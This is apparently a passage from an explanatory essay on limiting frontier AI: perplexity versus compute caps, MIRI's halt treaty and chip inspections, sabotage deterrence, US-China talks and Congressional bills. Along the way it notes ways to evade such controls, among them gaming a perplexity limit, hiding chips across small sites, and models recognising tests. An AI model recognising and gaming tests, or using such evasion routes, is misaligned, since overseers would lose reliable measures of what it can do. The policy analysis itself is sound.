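Training computation does well on the first two. A developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will need, and an inspector can estimate the number from the chips and the time. But computation is only an input, and better algorithms get more ability from the same amount of it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in less than six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 5 × 10^26 FLOP achieves today. A limit on computation would therefore have to fall over time to hold ability steady.

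Test scores measure ability more directly, but a developer gets the final scores only after training the model, when staff may already be using it or thieves may have copied it. Some tests become too easy within months, and models may recognise others as tests. A score can also depend as much on the software around the model, called the harness, as on the model itself. For example, a limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have permitted GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness but prohibited it with OpenAI's.

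Task length is easier for the public to understand, and it gives some indication of what a system might do unsupervised. But METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so enforcing a rule against systems that can do a month of skilled work alone would require a set of much longer tasks, which would take correspondingly longer to run.

### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If p is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, then

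log-perplexity = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is the quantity that imitation training maximises, with the sign reversed, so lower is better. If a model reads four tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, which means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* gives the simplest cases. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1.

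OpenAI published scores for its models on its own computer code. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
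| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown | 50–51% |

The first ChatGPT and groundbreaking mathematics are ten percentage points apart in that column. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining improvements as soon as 2027, much as it did with solutions to open problems in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

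He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would also agree on what they must achieve before anyone passes it, such as developing a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not set the first limit or a date.

### What perplexity leaves out

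Pachocki lists four problems with his proposal, and the most serious is probably that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve far harder problems, but its perplexity stays the same. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. A workable rule would therefore need separate limits on reinforcement learning and on how long models may reason.

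Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000-byte file, and the values of −ln p add up to 200 for each. If one company's system divides the file into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, the models' log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which would give both models the same score of about 0.29.

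Microsoft could already compare itself with OpenAI because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies don't have that text, and Infocom reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's results because the text is OpenAI's private code. Anthropic has not published its own scores, and thezvi thinks securities law may make publishing them difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

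A developer could also stay within a limit on perplexity by training on less material that resembles the test. Its model would score worse on the test but remain just as capable elsewhere. Companies have always tried to lower their models' perplexity, so nobody has much experience of companies trying to keep it high.

Pachocki has two other caveats. The first is that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The second is that nobody knows the minimum possible score, which exists because even a perfect model could not predict every token. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only an eighth. Steps that look small could therefore remove much more of the avoidable error as models approach the minimum, so a cautious limit would leave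 a wide margin.

Despite these problems, perplexity has an advantage over computation because it reflects better pretraining algorithms. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, observing that efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop when it reaches the limit. Cotra called it a natural measure to build limits around. It looks most useful as an early warning alongside a limit on computation.

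### How inspectors could verify a halt

The most detailed plan for enforcing a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky and Soares belong to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of AI for as long as alignment takes, possibly decades, while people kept using existing systems.

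The United States and China would both have to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other governments to join because of the two countries' influence, and suggest sanctions for some that refuse.

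The agreement would divide training runs into three groups by computation:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, so the agreement would prohibit a new run of that size. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and because setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

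Inspectors would enforce this mainly by controlling chips. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. It would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have to do this in person until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors for the chips.

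A rough calculation shows why 16 is a sensible number. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to do 10^22 operations, four years to do 10^24, and nearly 2,000 years to do 5 × 10^26, the size of a large recent training run. A small group with a few chips could therefore do research but could not secretly train a frontier model with today's methods.

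A group that spreads its chips across many small sites would be harder to detect. A hundred hidden sites with 16 chips each could in principle complete 10^24 operations in two weeks. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which a government could easily afford. Connecting distant sites would slow the work a good deal, but inspectors would still have to look for patterns of small purchases as well as large data centres.

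Recent experience with export controls suggests that tracking chips takes more effort than governments have so far made. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. American officials investigated it for months before blacklisting it on 23 November. The affair has led Nvidia to require some foreign data centres to verify where its chips are, and a treaty would need such verification too.

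### Restrictions on research, and the costs

Limits on chips would become less effective as algorithms improved, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. They want these restrictions to be narrow and compare them with existing ones on nuclear and chemical weapons. This part of the plan looks hardest to enforce, because a better training algorithm can be a page of mathematics, which is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant that is large and needs unusual equipment.

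AI has made the problem worse since the draft was written. The draft aimed to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and AI already does part of that work. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre was only running existing models might miss that those models were looking for better algorithms. Checking would require seeing what the models were working on, which companies and armies would both resist.

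Scher and colleagues openly describe the drawbacks of their plan. People would give up some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The plan would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and some governments might abuse the powers they were given to enforce it. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk that people tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but acknowledge that the political will did not exist.

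The agreement also has no clear end point. A company could show that it was complying by not training anything, but the halt could end only after researchers showed that alignment was solved. The countries in charge would then face the same problem of judging safety as Amodei's proposed agency, with several decades of investment depending on their decision.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain countries without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country making an aggressive bid for superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this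 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already in this position.

The threat of sabotage deters a developer from racing only if a successful attack would leave it worse off than stopping. In the lower-risk game, a developer gets 8 by racing alone and 6 if both stop. If sabotage only ended the project and left the developer with 6, the developer would lose nothing by trying to race. If sabotage also destroyed equipment and left the developer with 4, the threat would deter it only if an attack was more than 50% likely to succeed.

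AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A government can usually tell that another country has launched missiles, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. It might attack too late, or attack an ordinary commercial project. A country can also prepare for sabotage by keeping copies of its models and spreading its chips among many sites, so that an attack only delays the project.

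The timing also differs, because sabotage has to come before the superintelligence is finished, while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and a country can threaten it even if it expects to lose the war. Katzke and Futerman had already argued that this makes a race dangerous, since a government might convince itself that it could keep a limited strike from growing into a nuclear war. The country it attacked could see a strike meant as a measured warning as the start of that war.

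To reduce some of these dangers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish ordinary AI from a bid for dominance. These measures would help, but they require considerable cooperation. Two governments that had agreed on which projects were acceptable and how to inspect them would have settled much of what a treaty needs. The threat of sabotage is more plausible as a penalty for breaking such an agreement than as a substitute for one.

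### The United States and China

The two governments are still far from a treaty or an agreed threat. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, in which the companies promised internal and external audits. AP reports that Trump favours "self-policing" and resists anything that could hold the industry back. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his administration has nonetheless given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

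Trump and Xi Jinping also met in September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described much the same agreement but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

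An incident channel might prevent a war that nobody intended. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The same two steps would help enforce a limit on training, but neither government's account of the September agreement includes one.

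Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that this would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump also said that both leaders want AI regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). That same week, his administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

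The agreement on military decisions restricts how people use AI, so a developer could comply fully and still train the most capable system it could. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the US-China relationship may not support much more than the September summit achieved. He also thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Each government still seems to think it would benefit from racing.

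### Bills in Congress

American law could change sooner. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Several bills would give the government power over frontier models.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block releases and limit the pace of development |
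| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not applicable | Permanently ban superintelligence |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would let an office in the Commerce Department limit how quickly a company's models improve, or how much computation and other resources go into them. The office could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill dealt directly with the pace of development. The act would let officials set a line based on computation or perplexity without writing into law a number that might soon be out of date.

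Passing it over Trump's objections would be difficult. Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. A new bipartisan House group on AI safety might recruit more.

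A group called Irreplaceable, which models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, began a campaign in December to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. The SAFE AI Act illustrates why the group is worried about time. Officials could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other powers would begin 18 months later, while Amodei's warning in September concerned the next 6 to 12 months.
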